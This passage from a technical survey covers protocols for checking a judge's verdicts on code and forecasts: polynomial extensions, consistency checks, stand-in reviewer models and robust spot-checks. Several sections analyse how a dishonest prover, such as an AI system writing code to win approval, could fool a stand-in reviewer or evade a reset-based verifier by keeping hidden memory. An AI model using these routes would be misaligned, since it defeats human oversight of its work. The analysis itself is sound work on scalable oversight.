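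Sometimes we know the direction of an effect, which can let us infer one verdict from another. If adding a lock never makes code defective, then code that is safe without a lock is also safe with one. But if the code is defective without a lock, we can't infer whether it is safe with one.

Breaking a question into parts can provide an exact rule for getting the verdict from the answers. A reviewer can say whether the input is unvalidated, the buffer is shared and the lock is held, and the defect rule then gives the verdict. But the parts are all about the same piece of code, so a reviewer who always overlooks one kind of unvalidated input will repeat the mistake each time. Errors can also accumulate. If the reviewer gets each of ten parts right 99% of the time, at least one answer may be wrong up to 10% of the time. If the reviewer's overall verdict disagrees with the one worked out from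 the parts, there is an error somewhere, but we don't know where.

Even when half the details change at random, the judge has to be reliable about random combinations. A reviewer who is right about 99% of the code that programmers write may still be poor at judging code with randomly chosen features.

### How small errors grow

Self-correction along a line also needs exact answers, while people often give approximate ones, such as probabilities. Suppose we use the formula for degree 3 with ordinary numbers, and each of the four answers is wrong by up to 0.01. The formula multiplies the errors by 4, 6, 4 and 1, so the result can be wrong by 0.15.

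For degree d, the multipliers are binomial coefficients, and they add up to 2^(d+1) − 1. At degree 10 that is 2,047, so an error of 0.01 in each answer can produce an error of about 20 in the result, which makes it useless if the right answer lies between 0 and 1. Independent errors partly cancel, but if they have a standard deviation of 0.01, the result still has a standard deviation of about 8. If we know the answer is 0 or 1, we can round the result, but to be sure of rounding correctly we would need every answer accurate to within about 0.00024.

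How much the errors grow depends on which points we ask about. With six questions on each side of the original, errors of 0.01 would grow to at most about 0.03 at degree 10. But if the coordinates are probabilities, an actual case is at a corner of the cube of possible points. A line going into the cube from that corner is outside the cube on the other side, where a probability would be below 0 or above 1, so all the meaningful questions are on one side. We could choose points very close to the corner, but there nearly all the probability is on the original case, so a mistake about that case would affect every answer.

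Researchers who study quantum computers have the same difficulty when they try to recover the permanent of a target matrix from approximate permanents of random matrices. *Exponential improvements to the average-case hardness of BosonSampling* (2024) notes that the errors grow exponentially when they extend the polynomial to the target matrix. A better formula would not help, because the approximate values cannot determine which polynomial is correct. *Noise and the frontier of quantum supremacy* (2021) describes polynomials that differ by less than the noise at the random matrices but enormously at the target.

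Taking a majority over several lines also stops working, since approximate results rarely match exactly. *Low Degree Testing over the Reals* (2022) uses the median instead. A few extreme results have little effect on the median, but if errors shift most of the results in the same direction, the median shifts too.

### Searching for exact rules automatically

For more than 40 years, mathematicians found rules like f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) by hand. Erata and colleagues built Bitween, a program that searches for such rules, and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Their definition of a randomized self-reduction requires, as above, that each question be uniformly random on its own and that a fixed formula recover the original answer from the replies.

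One of their discoveries concerns the S-shaped sigmoid curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is common in neural networks:

σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

For example, if σ(r) is 0.8 and σ(x + r) is 0.9, then σ(x) is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. Bitween found this reduction from 15 random samples, and its developers believe it is the first known for the sigmoid.

The basic version of Bitween runs a program at related inputs such as x, r, x + r, x − r and xr. It multiplies the outputs in various ways, then uses linear regression to look for an equation relating these products. It drops terms with very small coefficients, repeats the regression, and converts the remaining coefficients to simple fractions. Finally, the algebra program SymPy checks whether the two sides are identical.

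Erata and colleagues tested it on 80 mathematical functions, including logarithms, trigonometric functions and functions used in machine learning. The basic version found 87 reductions, covering 43 of the functions. In another version, a language model proposes new kinds of related input and can use Bitween's regression and SymPy to test its ideas. With Claude Opus 4.1, this version found 793 reductions, covering 64 functions. For e^(x²), where the basic version had found nothing, the model suggested the input √(x² + y²), which gives

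f(x)f(y) = f(√(x² + y²)).

The same model without those tools found 250 reductions. It also returned 172 equations that failed the algebraic check, compared with 26 when it had the tools. But for the smaller GPT-OSS-120B, function coverage fell slightly with tools, from 62% to 59%.

The algebraic check shows that an equation holds, but not that the related inputs are uniformly random. In a finite field, x + r is uniform for every x, but with ordinary numbers between −10 and 10, this holds only if the numbers wrap around at the ends.

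All the targets were mathematical functions with known formulas. Erata and colleagues also tried 17 functions of matrices and other algebraic objects, and found reductions for all of them. If the target were a reviewer's judgement, regression could still suggest an equation that fits the recorded verdicts, but SymPy would have no formula to check it against. Failure to find an equation would not show that none exists, since the search covers only some of the possible questions and equations.

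### Making forecasts consistent

Other researchers use looser rules, which require answers to be consistent but don't determine what they are. For instance, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested ten such rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured each violation by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning the US presidency, a gambler can bet against both and profit whoever wins.

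OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of checks on opposites and 56% of checks on paraphrases for questions from forecasting websites. A failure means an inconsistency at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

More consistent models also tended to be more accurate. For one rule about conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was as high as 0.92. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of this to stronger models being better at both consistency and forecasting. Other rules were less reliable indicators of accuracy. For the rule about opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on another.

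They then adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the violations. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other rules or become more accurate. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the checks on paraphrases and opposites perfectly.

Training a model to forecast can also change its consistency. After reinforcement learning, the model in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) had 15% fewer violations on the betting measure but became less consistent about opposites.

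*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) shows why adjusting the numbers alone can make a forecast less accurate. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second event implies the first, so these forecasts can't both be right. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction. But if the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was correct and the adjustment made it wrong.

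Their own method also uses the reasons behind the forecasts. For each question, a language model writes related ones, such as the opposite event or a larger winning margin. GPT-5.1 searches the web and forecasts each of them. A smaller model then reads all the forecasts and explanations together and revises the forecasts. They trained this smaller model on past questions with known outcomes, penalizing it for inaccuracy, inconsistency and moving too far from the original forecasts.

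They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not), so lower is better. On nearly 1,600 test questions, they compared several methods:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations about larger and smaller events |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues' method | −9.3% | −83% |
| Ten forecasts of the same question, combined | −6.6% | −53% |
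| Nearest perfectly consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without extra training | +4.0% | −100% |

The two perfectly consistent methods improved accuracy only slightly or reduced it. Asking the same question ten times did better than either, presumably because it averages out random variation. When Yuan and colleagues removed the explanations from their method, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore depended on evidence in the explanations, and the model had learned from real outcomes how to use it. In self-correction along a line, by contrast, the related answers alone are enough to correct an answer.

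### Finding labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used coherence to label data without any human answers. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of true/false labels with a high value of

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

Mutual predictability measures how well a language model can guess each label from all the others, and α sets its weight. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same maths problem, both labelled "true". Without the penalty for contradictions, the method sometimes gives every item the same label, which makes each label easy to predict.

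The search starts with eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, which helps it escape from a poor set of labels.

Wen and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels. The models judged solutions to school maths problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% after training on the correct labels. For claims involving common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. When choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, models trained on the coherent labels were 68.0% accurate, compared with 65.5% for models trained on human labels.

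These results are much better than the forecasting adjustments would suggest, probably because the model already contained good information about what a correct solution looks like, and the search brought it out. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that improvement through coherence succeeds when the model's initial probabilities are close to those of the process that produces the data.

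Making a model's answers coherent with one another cannot give it a relevant idea that it lacks. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then used the method to label pairs of poems by this preference without telling the model what the preference was. The method did no better than guessing.

More troublingly, the labels may be consistent with one another but track the wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several related methods, including one that uses less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's labels back to it as examples. They used political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When they asked for accuracy, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. In another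 test, they added a note to maths problems saying that some character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy.

The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements as about arithmetic. A person with the correct labels can see these failures, but people would use such methods when they don't have those labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that the failures could then go unnoticed.

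### Why coherent answers can be false

Many consistency rules treat truth and falsehood alike. If a list contains claims and their negations, we can reverse every answer and the answers will be just as consistent. Mutual predictability may favour one of the two sets of answers, but only because the model already assigns it a higher probability.

When two answers conflict, we can restore consistency by changing either one. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training a model so that the rules it states predict what it does. If a stated rule predicts a refusal but the model complies, training can either make the model refuse or relax the rule to allow the request. Both outcomes may be equally consistent, but one could be much more dangerous.

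Even the exact rules behind self-correction have this limit. Suppose a program computes the polynomial for the earlier variant of the defect rule, in which (0,0,0) also counts as defective:

p + (1 − x1)(1 − x2)(1 − x3).

This polynomial also has degree 3, so its values satisfy the formula for g(0) on every line, and self-correction will always report that (0,0,0) is defective. The method fails because the program is wrong at 83% of the points, far more than any corrector can tolerate. The program's answers are consistent with one another, so only a comparison with true values of p can reveal the failure.

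## Replacing the judge with a polynomial or a trained model

If we could ask a judge about non-Boolean points, we could use self-correction to repair the judge's occasional mistakes, and a verifier could check thousands of judgements by asking for a single value. Chen and colleagues published a protocol for this in July 2026. They describe it as a first step towards protocols for oracles that are "learnable" by a simple class of machine-learning models. A learned model could then provide the values that a human judge can't.

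### Checking many answers with one question

In an earlier example, a team would release a program with 10,000 functions only if the reviewer would approve every one. If just one function was bad, a verifier who asked about 100 of them had a 1% chance of finding it. With an extension of the reviewer's opinions, the verifier needs to ask only one question.

Suppose the program has only two functions. The first has unvalidated input and the second has a shared buffer, so the questions for the reviewer are (1,0) and (0,1). The prover numbers them 1 and 2 and finds the line that passes through both:

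G(t) = (2 − t, t − 1).

It then puts G into the extension of the reviewer's opinions, J̃(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − x1x2, which gives

F(t) = t² − 3t + 3.

F(1) and F(2) are both 1, so the reviewer considers both functions risky.

A lying prover who wants the second function to look safe needs a different polynomial, such as 2 − t, which is 1 at t = 1 and 0 at t = 2. The verifier draws a random number, say 5. The point G(5) is (−3, 4), or (14, 4) modulo 17, and J̃(14, 4) is 13. The correct polynomial also gives F(5) = 13. The false one gives −3, or 14 modulo 17, so the verifier rejects it. Both polynomials have degree at most 2, so they can agree on at most 2 of the 17 numbers the verifier might draw.

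The full protocol works for any computation that queries an oracle O, even if later questions depend on earlier answers:

1. The prover runs the computation and records its questions and the oracle's answers. It finds a polynomial G for which G(i) is the i-th question, and computes F(t) = O(G(t)).
2. It commits to G and F by sending two short strings that fix both polynomials.
3. It proves that it knows polynomials that match the commitments, and that the computation accepts when its i-th question is G(i) and the answer is F(i). For this it uses a protocol by Joe Kilian, in which the verifier reads only a short proof however long the computation is.
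4. The verifier draws a random u. The prover reveals G(u) and F(u), with a proof that they match the commitments.
5. The verifier asks the oracle for O(G(u)) and accepts if the reply equals F(u).

As in the sum-check protocol, the verifier must draw its number after the prover has fixed its polynomials.

Suppose the computation should reject, but a lying prover convinces the verifier that it accepts. In Kilian's protocol, someone who could rerun this prover from the same point with different random challenges could extract the polynomials it is using. The computation accepts with those polynomials. If F equaled O(G), all the answers would be genuine and the computation would accept with the real oracle too, which it doesn't. So F and O(G) are different polynomials. Both have degree at most S × d, where S is the number of gates in the computation and d is the degree of the oracle's polynomial,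 so they agree at u with probability at most S × d divided by the size of the field. If they disagree at u, the prover has to reveal a false value, which means breaking a commitment.

For 10,000 questions about code with 40 features, G has degree at most 9,999 in each coordinate and F has degree just under 400,000. With a prime close to 2^61, a false F passes the test at most about once in 5.8 trillion attempts, as long as the prover cannot break the cryptography.

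The verifier's running time grows in proportion to the combined length of the input and the longest question. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. An honest prover needs time polynomial in the size of the computation, but it must also query the extension. Determining F in this example takes nearly 400,000 values, of which only 10,000 are opinions about actual functions and the rest are at non-Boolean points.

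### What the oracle has to provide

The example gives each question several coordinates, but the formal definition in the July 2026 version of the paper encodes a question as a single field element and requires the degree to be polynomial in the question's length. If this means a polynomial in one variable, only constant oracles qualify once the questions are long, because any other oracle has degree at least 2^n for questions of up to n bits, by the root-counting argument.

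The paper's introduction describes the usual extension, which has one coordinate for each bit, and the protocol works with it. If questions have m bits, G consists of m polynomials, one for each coordinate, and the multilinear extension has degree at most m. The rest of the security proof is unchanged.

Chen and colleagues also adopt the convention that "oracle access" includes access at every field point. This is reasonable for a database, because a trusted host can compute the extension's value from the records. But a verifier that has to read the records itself can no longer choose its random point in advance and read them once, as it could in the protocol for a fixed database described earlier. Here the point is G(u), which depends on the prover's questions, so the verifier can't know it before the exchange.

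The convention assumes that a human reviewer can make a judgement that they cannot make. The protocol reduces 10,000 judgements to one, but that one is about code whose input is unvalidated "to the value 14" and whose buffer is shared "to the value 4".

### Whether the commitments are still secure

The protocol also depends on the difficulty of the short integer solution (SIS) problem, which is about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

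A simplified commitment shows the connection. The prover multiplies a list of small numbers by public random weights, adds the results and sends the total modulo 17. With weights 5, 7 and 3, the list (1, 1, 0) gives 12. But (0, 0, 4) also gives 12, so a prover could send 12 and decide later which list it meant. The difference between the lists is (1, 1, −4), a list of small numbers whose weighted sum is 0 modulo 17. The SIS problem is to find such a list that isn't all zeros. It is easy here, but cryptographers believe it is very hard when hundreds of weighted sums have to be 0 at once. A version called Module-SIS uses weights that follow an algebraic pattern, which makes commitments smaller and faster.

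On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this kind of pattern. Two weeks earlier, it had shared its results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers that published its assessment the same day as the algorithm. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm takes time n^O(log n) on lattices built from a fixed number of structured blocks of size n, which is far less than researchers had expected for large n. However, the attack is impractically slow for the block sizes in use. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest current standards. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the standards use blocks of size 256 to 1,024, while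 the attack has an advantage only at extremely large sizes.

CIRG's assessment mentions a related problem, "learning with errors", but not SIS. Still, Module-SIS also requires finding short vectors in structured lattices, so the attack may well apply to it. The unstructured version looks safer, since Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that they are secure. Shortly before the details came out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, co-author of the work on algebrization, wrote that he expected cryptographers to fall back on unstructured problems, although these need larger keys. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) says he had wondered for years why they did not use unstructured problems from the start.

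The damage to the protocol is therefore limited. Its security theorem assumes only that no polynomial-time program can solve SIS, and n^(log n) grows faster than any polynomial. A real system could use unstructured lattices or larger blocks. A lying prover would also have to break the commitment during the exchange, because breaking it later would not change the verifier's decision.

### Fitting a polynomial to the judge's answers

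Chen and colleagues leave learnable oracles and all experiments to future work. A simple way to pursue their idea would be to fit a polynomial to the judge. We could record 1,000 yes/no facts about each piece of code, collect the judge's verdicts on a few thousand pieces, and look for a polynomial with few terms that predicts the verdicts. The polynomial would have a value at every field point, so the verifier could calculate the answer to its last question.

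Most fitted polynomials give values such as 0.9 instead of 1. We can multiply the coefficients by 1,000 and round them to whole numbers, then have the computation determine which values count as "yes". Chen and colleagues note that their protocols extend easily to oracles with answers longer than one bit.

We saw that short formulas can predict protein measurements well. But by Nisan and Szegedy's theorem, a polynomial of degree d with real coefficients that exactly computes a yes/no verdict can depend on at most d × 2^(d−1) variables. That limit is 448 for degree 7 and 1,024 for degree 8, so exactly matching a reviewer whose verdicts depend on 1,000 facts takes a polynomial of degree at least 8.

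The proof compares two bounds on how often each fact changes the verdict. If a fact changes the verdict in at least one case, subtracting the polynomial with the fact absent from the polynomial with it present gives a multilinear polynomial that has degree at most d − 1 and is not always 0. Such a polynomial is non-zero in at least a 1/2^(d−1) fraction of cases, so the fact changes the verdict in at least that fraction of cases.

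These shares also add up to at most d. If we code "absent" and "no" as −1, and "present" and "yes" as 1, the squares of the polynomial's coefficients add up to 1. The share of cases in which a fact changes the verdict is the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that contain it. Adding up the shares therefore counts each squared coefficient once for every fact in its term, which is at most d times. If every share is at least 1/2^(d−1) and the total is at most d, there are at most d × 2^(d−1) facts.

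| Degree | Most facts that can matter | Smallest share of cases in which a relevant fact matters | Possible terms with 1,000 facts | Most terms a yes/no function can have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 1 in 4 | 167 million | 16 |
| 5 | 80 | 1 in 16 | 8.3 trillion | 256 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 1 in 128 | 2.4 × 10^19 | 16,384 |

A general polynomial of degree 8 in 1,000 variables has so many terms that we could never collect enough verdicts to determine each coefficient separately. Yes/no functions have far fewer terms, as the last column shows. With the −1 and 1 coding, every coefficient of a yes/no function of degree d is a whole-number multiple of 1/2^(d−1). The square of any non-zero coefficient is therefore at least 1/4^(d−1), and since the squares add up to 1, there are at most 4^(d−1) such coefficients. At degree 8 that is 16,384 terms, which a verifier could easily evaluate, but finding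 them among 2.4 × 10^19 candidates is hard.

Some plausible ways of judging have low degree. Suppose a reviewer follows a flow chart and checks at most ten facts about each piece of code, with each answer determining the next check. The chart can contain up to 1,023 different facts, but its polynomial has degree at most 10, because each route through the chart contributes a product of at most ten factors.

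Rare exceptions require high degree. At degree 8, every fact that matters at all must change the verdict in at least one case in 128, counting all combinations of facts equally. A fact that matters in only one case in a million requires degree at least 21. Security flaws can easily be that specific. Suppose code is unsafe only when 21 particular features are all present. The exact polynomial is the product of 21 variables, but a polynomial that is always 0 gives the right verdict in all but one of about 2 million cases. It would be an excellent fit by the usual measure of accuracy, even though it would approve the unsafe code.

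Also, no polynomial in the 1,000 facts can detect a flaw that depends on something not among them.

### Proving what a stand-in model answered

A neural network doesn't need the fixed list because it can take the code itself as input. We could train one to predict the reviewer's verdicts and use it as a stand-in for the reviewer. Unlike the reviewer's brain, the network has a circuit we can write down. It repeatedly multiplies lists of numbers by tables of known numbers, called weights, and applies simple functions to the results.

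Most of the work is matrix multiplication, for which the sum-check protocol is especially good. Take two small matrices and their product:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, row 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A, row 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B, row 0 | 5 | 6 |
| B, row 1 | 7 | 8 |
| AB, row 0 | 19 | 22 |
| AB, row 1 | 43 | 50 |

If we treat the row and column numbers as coordinates, the multilinear extensions of A, B and their product are

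- Ã(r, c) = 1 + 2r + c
- B̃(r, c) = 5 + 2r + c
- C̃(r, c) = 19 + 24r + 3c + 4rc

The rule for multiplying matrices also holds for the extensions, so C̃(r, c) always equals Ã(r, 0)B̃(0, c) + Ã(r, 1)B̃(1, c). At r = 2 and c = 3, the left side is 19 + 48 + 9 + 24 = 100, and the right side is 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100. If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, C̃(2, 3) would have been 106, and the verifier would have noticed.

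Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. To check the result, the verifier runs 12 rounds of the sum-check protocol with the prover, then needs one value from the extension of each matrix. If the model's owner has already committed to the weights, the prover can reveal the value for the weight matrix with a short proof.

The functions between the multiplications take more effort. A common one replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. The prover can write each number in binary, with a sign bit s that is 1 if the number is negative, and prove that the output is (1 − s) times the input. It also has to prove that each bit b is 0 or 1 by showing that b² = b. For other functions, the prover can use a table of rounded values.

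As in other circuits, the degree can grow with every layer, so the prover commits to the numbers in each layer and proves that each layer follows from the one before.

Chiesa and colleagues cite zero-knowledge proof systems that do this for networks ranging from convolutional ones, often used for images, to large language models. The verifier learns that the output is correct without learning the weights. Other systems they cite prove that someone trained a model as claimed. Such a proof could show that a stand-in was trained on the reviewer's recorded verdicts by an agreed method, and that nobody had secretly replaced it with a more lenient model.

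A verifier who has the weights may not need a proof, because they can run the model themselves. A model with 10 billion weights does about 20 billion operations for each token it reads. Judging 10,000 functions of 1,000 tokens each would take about 2 × 10^17 operations, or 33 minutes on a machine that does 100 trillion per second. A proof is more useful when the weights are secret, when the verifier has very little computing power, or when many verifiers want to check the same result.

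To prove an exact output, the prover and verifier also have to fix details that normally vary. A language model often generates text by random sampling, so the two parties have to agree on the random numbers. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds fractions, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits. Proof systems that use a finite field usually prove the output of a version of the model with weights converted to whole numbers, and this version may occasionally give a different verdict from the original.

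Once a network replaces the reviewer, the computation contains no oracle, only known circuits. The classical proof systems therefore work, and the verifier does not need to ask a person anything. But the proof establishes only that a model with certain weights answered "not risky". It provides no evidence about how well the model learned to match the reviewer, who might have answered differently.

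### When a dishonest prover chooses the questions

We can measure how often a substitute agrees with the reviewer by comparing them on random samples. As before, agreement on about 300 functions suggests that they disagree on at most 1% of functions from the same source. This is weak evidence about functions that an AI system wrote to get approval.

With a true extension of the reviewer's judgement, the test F(u) = O(G(u)) detects a false answer with the same high probability whatever the questions are. If the verifier uses a fitted polynomial or a stand-in model instead, the test still catches any lie about the substitute's answers. But a dishonest prover can pass the test by truthfully reporting the substitute's answer to a question that the substitute gets wrong.

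Such cases are easy to find when the polynomial is public, because the prover can read its terms and see which combinations of features are missing from it. In the example with 21 features, the fitted polynomial is always 0, which counts as approval, so the prover can combine all 21 features and truthfully prove that the polynomial is 0 on the result.

A neural network's errors are harder to find by inspection, but the prover can search for them. Suppose the model approves one in 10,000 versions of a dangerous function. A prover that can run the model on 30,000 independent versions has a 95% chance of finding one the model approves. The resulting proof will be valid. Access to the weights would make the search easier, because the prover could calculate which small changes to the code make approval more likely.

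Keeping the weights secret would slow the prover down. The model's owner could run it and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the verdicts are genuine. But if the prover can submit code repeatedly and see the verdicts, it can still search by trial and error, or train its own copy of the model on those verdicts.

In the protocol, the verifier draws u only after the prover has committed to its polynomials. The verifier could also take a similar precaution here by training a new stand-in after the prover hands over the code, and using it only once. This would keep the prover from searching for code that fools that particular model, but models trained on the same verdicts are still likely to share some errors. If none of the recorded examples contains a certain kind of attack, a prover could guess that a new model will miss it too.

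Self-correction does not solve this problem either. The stand-in's circuit determines the values of its polynomial at non-Boolean points, so self-correction from those values reproduces the stand-in's wrong verdicts.

The reviewer could check a random sample of the questions from the computation. With 100 checks, the reviewer will almost certainly find an error if the model is wrong about 5% of 10,000 functions, but has only a 1% chance, as before, if it is wrong about a single function. Random checks are therefore enough only when a few wrong answers cannot change the output, the condition Chen and colleagues impose in their protocols for robust computations.

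## Tolerating wrong answers instead of using polynomials

A liar can change the output of a robust computation only by falsifying many answers. The verifier is therefore likely to catch the liar by checking a few answers at random, without asking the judge about a non-Boolean point.

### How many answers to check

Guan and colleagues call a computation ε-robust on a given input if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the judge's answers are wrong. Because a false answer can change which question comes next, they compare each answer with what the judge would say to the question actually asked, even if earlier false answers led to that question.

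Suppose a program with 10,000 functions advances to the next stage of testing if the reviewer would approve at least 9,000 of them, but the reviewer would approve only 8,400. To get the program through, a lying prover has to report at least 600 rejections as approvals, so at least 6% of its answers are false. If the verifier asks the reviewer about 50 functions at random, the chance of missing all the false answers is at most 0.94^50, or about 4.5%.

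In general, a false output requires more than a share ε of false answers, so t random checks miss them all with probability at most

(1 − ε)^t ≤ e^(−εt).

With t = (ln 6)/ε, this chance is at most 1/6. For ε = 1%, that means 180 checks, whether the computation involves 10,000 questions or 10 billion. Reducing the chance to one in a million takes about 1,400 checks.

The same rule is much less robust if the reviewer would approve 8,999 functions, because a single false answer then changes the output. A verifier who still assumes that ε is 6% and makes 50 checks will find the false answer 0.5% of the time. The verifier has to know ε in advance, since these protocols do not test it.

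Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption for human judgement, because people make mistakes and an output that depends on a few of their answers would not mean much. This argument is good when the output is an average of many opinions, but weaker when the reviewer is looking for dangerous defects, since one correct report can matter a great deal.

### Using polynomials on the record

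For a simple count of approvals, the verifier doesn't need a prover, because it can question the reviewer about random functions directly. A prover becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, a review might start with the main program and ask about another function only if the reviewer considers the code that calls it risky. The verifier then can't work out the 7,000th question without the answers that led to it.

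The prover therefore records the whole computation, including every question, answer and gate value. If we replace each call to the reviewer with the recorded answer, we have an ordinary circuit with no oracle. The prover can use classical methods to show that the output follows from the recorded answers. The verifier then picks some of the recorded questions at random, puts them to the reviewer, and compares the replies with the recorded answers.

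These methods still use polynomials, but they apply them to the record. The prover uses an error-correcting code to turn the record into a longer list, so that any two different records give lists that differ in many places. Low-degree extensions have a similar effect. In Guan and colleagues' protocol, the sum-check protocol reduces a claim about entries in the record to one value of the record's multilinear extension, which the prover can compute because it has the whole record. The reviewer sees only questions about actual code.

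Chen and colleagues published the first protocols of this kind in July 2026. Their verifier has to check both that each sampled question is the right one and that its answer is true. If the question depends on earlier answers, the verifier has to check some of those too, working back one level at a time. But the step that produces a question need not be robust, even if the final output is. A prover could exploit this by changing which earlier answers it claims as the verifier works backwards, so the prover has to send a checksum of each level's answers at the start. The number of questions to the judge grows roughly with the number of levels divided by ε. A cryptographic version needs only about 1/ε questions but is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

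### Resetting the prover

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues removed both the extra questions and the cryptography by using the fact that whoever runs an AI model can save its state and later restore it. The restored model has no memory of what happened in between.

Their prover computes its long encoded record but does not send it. The verifier asks for one entry, restores the prover to its state just after it finished the record, and repeats this for each entry it needs. Each reply can depend on the record and the current question, but not on the verifier's other questions. A lying prover therefore does no better than if it had written down the whole record in advance.

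Guan and colleagues show that a verifier who can reset a single prover can also use any protocol that needs two provers who cannot communicate, such as the one for resolution proofs described earlier. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described an earlier form of this idea for debate, in which a copy of a debater is saved whenever it makes a statement. The opponent could later question the copy, which would not know how the debate had continued. This could expose a debater who kept changing what an ambiguous statement meant.

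The honest prover's running time grows in proportion to the size of the computation. The verifier reads the circuit once in advance, and its time for each run then depends mainly on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε. The guarantee requires no cryptographic assumptions, so it holds against provers with unlimited computing power. Avoiding cryptography also saves time. On a batch of hash-function evaluations, which involves no oracle, the resettable prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as the prover in Flock, a leading cryptographic proof system.

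All of this assumes that the prover keeps no memory outside the saved state. If it can write to a file that the verifier does not restore, it can record information about the earlier questions there, and the guarantee fails. So the verifier would have to run the model in a closed environment and restore everything in it. This is realistic for a model that only produces text, but much harder for an agent with access to the internet.

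### A test with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with a small image classifier as the judge, using images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The classifier predicts the digit from only six of an image's non-zero pixels, and it is right 59.4% of the time when those pixels are chosen at random. Each circuit computes whether the classifier would predict a particular digit for more than half of many random sets of six pixels.

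The circuits made between 256 and about 67 million calls to the classifier. At every size, the typical circuit tolerated about 31% wrong answers, so the number of questions needed to check the output hardly changed. The median was about 76, which kept the chance of accepting a false output below one in a trillion.

The verifier's running time grew from 0.45 to 1.9 milliseconds. Evaluating the circuit directly was faster for small circuits but slower for those making about seven million calls or more, and took 16 milliseconds for the largest. This comparison understates the possible saving, because each call only looked up a precomputed answer from the classifier. If a person needed a minute for each answer, 76 answers would take just over an hour and 67 million about 128 years.

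But the honest prover needs all 67 million answers. If a person is the judge, the prover will have to predict most of them and will sometimes be wrong. The verifier rejects after a single mismatch, so a prover that predicts each answer with 99% accuracy would pass 76 checks less than half the time.

The verifier could allow a few mismatches. With 76 checks and ε = 31%, a prover with a false output would average at least 23 mismatches, while the honest prover would average fewer than one. If the verifier allowed up to eight, it would almost never reject the honest prover, and would accept a false output less than once in 10,000 times. The same allowance would cover a reviewer who sometimes answers the same question differently. But if ε were only 1%, the verifier couldn't tell honest mistakes from lies.

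The experiment shows that the protocol can treat a judge as a black box. It never uses the classifier's weights, and it queries the classifier only on images. The protocol would need the same number of checks with any other source of yes/no answers, including a person, if the computation had the same margin for error.

It doesn't show that computations based on human judgement have such a margin, because Guan and colleagues built the majority vote into their circuits and chose 50 images for which the smallest circuit was correct and tolerated at least one wrong answer in eight. They also point out that for a simple majority like this, the verifier could have managed without a prover by sampling about as many of the classifier's answers. All the provers in the reported runs were honest, so the only evidence that the protocol catches dishonest provers is the mathematical proof.

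### One decisive flaw among 10,000

As before, suppose the team will release a program only if the reviewer would approve all 10,000 of its code fragments, and exactly one has a flaw. One false answer changes the output from "reject" to "release". If ε were 1/10,000, the computation would have to tolerate one wrong answer, so ε must be smaller. The formula (ln 6)/ε then gives more than 17,900 checks, which is more than the number of fragments. In this case, the verifier in Guan and colleagues' protocol checks every answer.

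A more exact calculation hardly helps, because the verifier must still check 8,334 of the 10,000 fragments to have a 5/6 chance of choosing the flawed one. This kind of calculation underlies the earlier result that no protocol can save many questions for every oracle computation.

If 200 fragments were flawed, a lying prover would have to falsify 200 answers, and about 90 checks would be enough. So spot checks work well only when many fragments are flawed. We could make the rule more robust by releasing any program with at most 100 flawed fragments, but an attacker may need only one flaw.

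Chen and colleagues suggest making a computation robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes but does not help the verifier catch a prover who chooses where to lie. With five reviewers for each fragment, there are 50,000 answers, and the prover has to falsify only three of them, all about the flawed fragment. The verifier would need about 22,500 answers to have a 5/6 chance of finding one of the three, compared with 8,334 with one reviewer per fragment.

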